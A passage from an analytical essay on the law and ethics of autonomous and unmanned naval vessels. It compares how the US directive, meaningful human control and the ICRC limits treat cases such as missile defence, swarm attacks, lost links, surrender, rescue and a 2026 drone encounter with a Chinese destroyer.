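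One reply, a good one in mid-ocean, is that the open sea contains few civilians, so there is usually little to judge. Suppose a commander lets missile vessels attack any surface contact that matches a target description inside a square box. The table gives the average number of civilian vessels that would be in the box at some point. It assumes that they sail at ten knots in random directions, with one vessel per 1,000 square nautical miles in the open ocean and one per 5 square nautical miles in crowded water.

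| Size of the box and duration | Open ocean | Crowded water |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 nautical miles, 30 minutes | 0.06 | 11 |
| 5 × 5 nautical miles, 2 hours | 0.15 | 30 |
| 10 × 10 nautical miles, 2 hours | 0.35 | 71 |

In the open ocean, the smallest box would contain a civilian vessel about once in 18 attacks. In crowded water, the same order would expose 11 civilian vessels to any mistake the software made. The Strait of Hormuz is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and in peacetime tankers, cargo ships, ferries, dhows and fishing boats use it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also operate small speedboats there. The civilians who died on Flight 655 were flying over these waters, so even an accurate chart of shipping would not have shown them.

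The navies in these plans expect to fight near coasts and straits as well as in mid-ocean. The reply therefore works for some attacks but fails in the places where US forces have recently used sea drones. A single mistake involving a ferry can also kill hundreds of people.

A more serious objection to the second premise is that a person can make the judgement beforehand. A commander who chooses the area, the type of target and the time may have hours to study the traffic and take legal advice, while the operator has seconds. The ICRC partly agrees, arguing that people must assess an autonomous attack before they activate the weapon, since the weapon selects its target afterwards. That assessment has to cover every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and account for foreseeable changes.

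The table shows why this is practical only with tight limits. A commander can find out what is in a 25-square-mile box in mid-ocean and have a fair idea of what could enter it in half an hour, but nobody can do that for 71 unknown vessels. A day-long order to attack "hostile boats" near Hormuz would leave the software to judge which boats were hostile, however carefully the commander worded it.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages, such as design and testing, cannot replace control when the weapon is used. It also suggests that these systems may need to be designed and used at human speed. In a naval attack, that could mean allowing one launch every 30 seconds so that an officer could check each target. That pace would be acceptable against slow boats but disastrous against missiles.

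Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that people make mistakes. The crew of Vincennes shot down an airliner that their own instruments showed climbing. If software made fewer such errors, insisting on human judgement could lead to more deaths and so be less humane. But a low error rate in tests does not show how software will perform against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once. The law also places its duties on people, so a commander needs good reason, which can include test results, to expect that a particular attack in a particular place will hit a lawful target.

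The third premise is often false, because boats and submarines usually approach slowly enough for an operator to check them. When an operator lacks time, it may be because the navy gave that operator seven vessels. The premise is most convincing when attackers emerge from ordinary traffic at close range, or when many contacts need decisions at once.

Automatic missile defence is a counterexample to the whole argument. Nobody assesses each missile before a ship's gun fires, yet most governments accept these guns. The ICRC notes that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a person who can intervene. *Autonomous weapons* describes the ICRC's proposed rules as in line with current military practice.

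The conclusion should therefore be narrower. An attack is outside human control if neither the commander beforehand nor the operator at the time could judge what it would hit. Missile defence is under human control because hardly anything civilian flies five metres above the sea at 300 metres a second, so a captain can judge in advance that an object doing so is a weapon. A captain cannot make the same judgement about every speedboat in a strait.

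### Five cases

The table compares the standards, using the 2023 version of the US directive and a fairly strict reading of meaningful human control.

| Case | US directive | Meaningful human control | ICRC limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shot at a missile | Allowed with supervision | Yes, if the crew can judge the risk and stop the system | Within the limits if no civilians are near |
| Software picks out fast boats among fishing boats | Possible after senior review | No | Outside the limits |
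| Officer fires a torpedo at a probable submarine | Allowed | Yes, if the officer examined the evidence | Do not apply, because a person chose the target |
| Link lost after an officer approves a target | Weapon may continue but may not choose a new target | Depends on how quickly the situation changes | Do not apply unless the weapon chooses its own target |
| One approval for a ten-vessel attack | Allowed if the officer selected the group of targets | Only if the officer could assess every target | Apply if the vessels choose targets themselves |

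#### An automatic shot at a missile

All three standards permit a ship to defend itself this way, but the case is less clear if an unmanned missile vessel fires to protect a control ship several kilometres away. The directive's exemptions cover weapons that defend the crewed ship carrying them and weapons that defend unmanned vessels. An unmanned vessel defending a crewed ship does not clearly fit either exemption, so senior officials might have to review it first. A review would be sensible because the vessel depends on a link and on accurate positions for both itself and the crewed ship.

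#### Fast boats among fishing boats

The clearest failure of human control is letting software choose which speedboats to attack when there are civilians all around. A speedboat is not military by nature, and becomes a target because of who is using it and what they are doing. The ICRC would also forbid autonomous weapons that target people directly, although a navy could reply that it was targeting the boat rather than its crew.

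The US directive would not rule out the attack. It would require a review, realistic testing and a commander's judgement. Any of these could lead to a refusal, but an outsider cannot predict from the text whether they would. If an operator approves each shot, the system counts as semi-autonomous and the ICRC's limits no longer apply. Whether that approval is meaningful depends on how clear the camera picture is and how long the operator has to study it.

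#### A torpedo at a probable submarine

The officer has time here but may have poor evidence. In the earlier example with two independent classifiers, 43% of the alarms that passed both checks were real submarines. The law sets no percentage at which an officer may fire, but it requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, and sending another vessel to listen for half an hour is usually feasible.

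Most false contacts would be whales, wrecks or noise, so firing at one would probably kill nobody. The worst mistake would be to hit a friendly or neutral submarine. An officer therefore needs to know how likely the contact is to be an enemy submarine, not just how likely it is to be a submarine.

A homing torpedo steers itself after launch, but a person has already chosen the contact to attack. An unmanned vehicle that waits on the seabed and attacks the next submarine to pass is autonomous under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. Its commander would need to rule out friendly and neutral submarines for as long as it stayed armed.

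#### A link lost after approval

Crews normally lose contact with many weapons after firing them. They cannot recall a shell and may be unable to recall a missile, but these weapons usually arrive within seconds or minutes. An explosive boat travelling at 35 knots takes 17 minutes to cover ten nautical miles. The law obliges attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive, but operators who have lost the link to the boat would not find out.

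A navy should make each approval expire, and sooner for a moving target than for a fixed one. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines is a useful precedent. It requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving its user's control, and a torpedo to become harmless if it misses. An explosive USV is probably not a mine under the treaty, but the reason for the rule applies to it too. The Ukrainian boat that exploded at Constanța had been out of contact since the previous afternoon.

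#### One approval for ten vessels

The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. One order to ten such vessels could therefore begin ten attacks, and the commander would have to consider whether each was lawful. If each assessment took 30 seconds, ten would take five minutes, so an officer who approved all ten attacks in 15 seconds could only have assessed them all beforehand.

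The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of targets. If the officer is 98% sure of each of the ten targets and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. At 95%, the chance is 40%.

A single approval can be reasonable for an attack on ten identified warships with one vessel assigned to each. It is much harder to justify if the vessels divide the targets among themselves and change the plan as they go. The ICRC thinks complex swarms that use machine learning would probably be unlawful by nature, because a commander could not reasonably anticipate their effects. That seems too broad. If a swarm can choose only among ten targets an officer has already checked, the commander knows which ships it could attack, even though the order may be unpredictable.

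### Is an unmanned vessel a warship?

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command and has a crew under military discipline. An unmanned vessel can easily meet the first two conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether remote operators count as its crew. The US Navy's legal handbook allows remote manning, and the definition does not explicitly require the crew to be aboard.

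The question matters because the law of naval warfare traditionally allows only warships to attack or capture other ships. A navy could avoid the question by treating a small explosive boat as a weapon of the control ship, much like a torpedo. That description suits a seven-metre boat that destroys itself, but it is hard to apply to a 180-foot vessel that crosses an ocean and fires its own missiles.

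Vessels operated by a company's employees, as in Britain's Atlantic Net, are a harder problem because they have no crew under military discipline. Such a vessel could search for submarines, but a navy that wanted it to attack one would be wise to put its own officers and sailors in control.

Warship status matters less for protection from seizure in peacetime, because other government vessels on non-commercial service also have immunity. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took a small US underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. The US government called the drone sovereign property, but the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the drone was a ship.

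### Surrender and rescue

It is illegal to attack people who have clearly surrendered. A crew might stop the engines, lower the flag, wave something white or raise their hands. Radar would show only that the boat had stopped, and a camera may not pick up the other signals from several miles away.

An unmanned vessel is not unlawful merely because it cannot recognise a surrender, since a missile in flight cannot do so either. But if the vessel stays in the fight and can fire again, its operator has a chance to notice a surrender. The operator therefore needs to be able to hear the enemy's radio calls and look through the camera between shots. A loudspeaker would also help, since a crew facing an empty boat may not know how to surrender to it.

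The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires both sides, after each engagement, to take all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Small USVs have little room and no medical staff, but the Corsair rescue off Oman showed that one can pick people up. Others could drop a life raft, mark the position or keep a camera on survivors until a ship arrives.

Unmanned vessels might even expand a captain's legal duties. A captain can reasonably refuse to stop a destroyer to pick up survivors when an enemy submarine may be nearby. That justification is weaker if the captain could send an unmanned boat instead.

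### When an unmanned vessel approaches

On 16 June 2026 a small drone boat filmed a Chinese Type 052D guided-missile destroyer about 105 kilometres north-west of Luzon, in the Philippines. The boat, a Lightfish, belonged to Seasats, a private Californian company. Seasats believes this was the first footage of its kind by a private US firm, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026).

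One or two people can carry a Lightfish, which costs about $240,000. *Американський морський дрон наблизився до китайського есмінця* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, notes that such a boat could in theory threaten a billion-dollar warship. Seasats says its boats have met Chinese warships many times over the years. A foreign ministry, apparently China's, responded to the footage by asking others not to approach its naval ships closely because of the risk of accidents.

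The encounter took place outside any country's territorial waters, which extend at most 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast, but inside the zone where the Philippines controls fishing and seabed resources. Ships of all countries may sail there. Both vessels had to avoid a collision. Coming close and filming would not by itself have given the destroyer's crew a right to open fire. They could act in self-defence only if they reasonably believed an attack was under way or imminent.

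The crew could not have been certain from the boat's appearance whether it carried a camera or an explosive charge, since both can fit in similar hulls. The absence of people aboard also does not show who owns the boat. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the US and Chinese navies accepted in 2014, provides signals and safe distances for naval ships, but it is voluntary and was not written for a private drone.

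A boat's speed and persistence are better evidence of hostile intent than its presence. At five knots, a boat takes 12 minutes to cover the last nautical mile to a ship. In that time, the ship's crew can call it by radio, signal with lights and sound, and change course to see whether it follows. If it does, they can try to block it or foul its propeller before they consider firing. At 35 knots, the boat covers the same distance in 103 seconds, which may leave time for only one warning and one turn.

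Sinking an unmanned boat by mistake kills nobody aboard, so crews may be tempted to shoot early. When the evidence is balanced, this is a good reason to sink the boat rather than risk a ship, but it does not justify sinking every drone that comes near. If the boat belongs to a navy, its government may treat the sinking as an attack, and the next crew on either side will expect violence.

An unmanned boat's operators can prevent much of the danger in encounters with warships by broadcasting its identity, keeping a clear distance and answering radio calls. If they lose the link, its software should turn it away from warships, since nobody aboard can reply to a warning. A navy may not want to do any of this in wartime, when the enemy may lawfully attack its military unmanned vessels on sight. A civilian research boat remains protected even then, unless it is helping one side to fight, but a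 warship's crew would still have to tell it apart from a military one.
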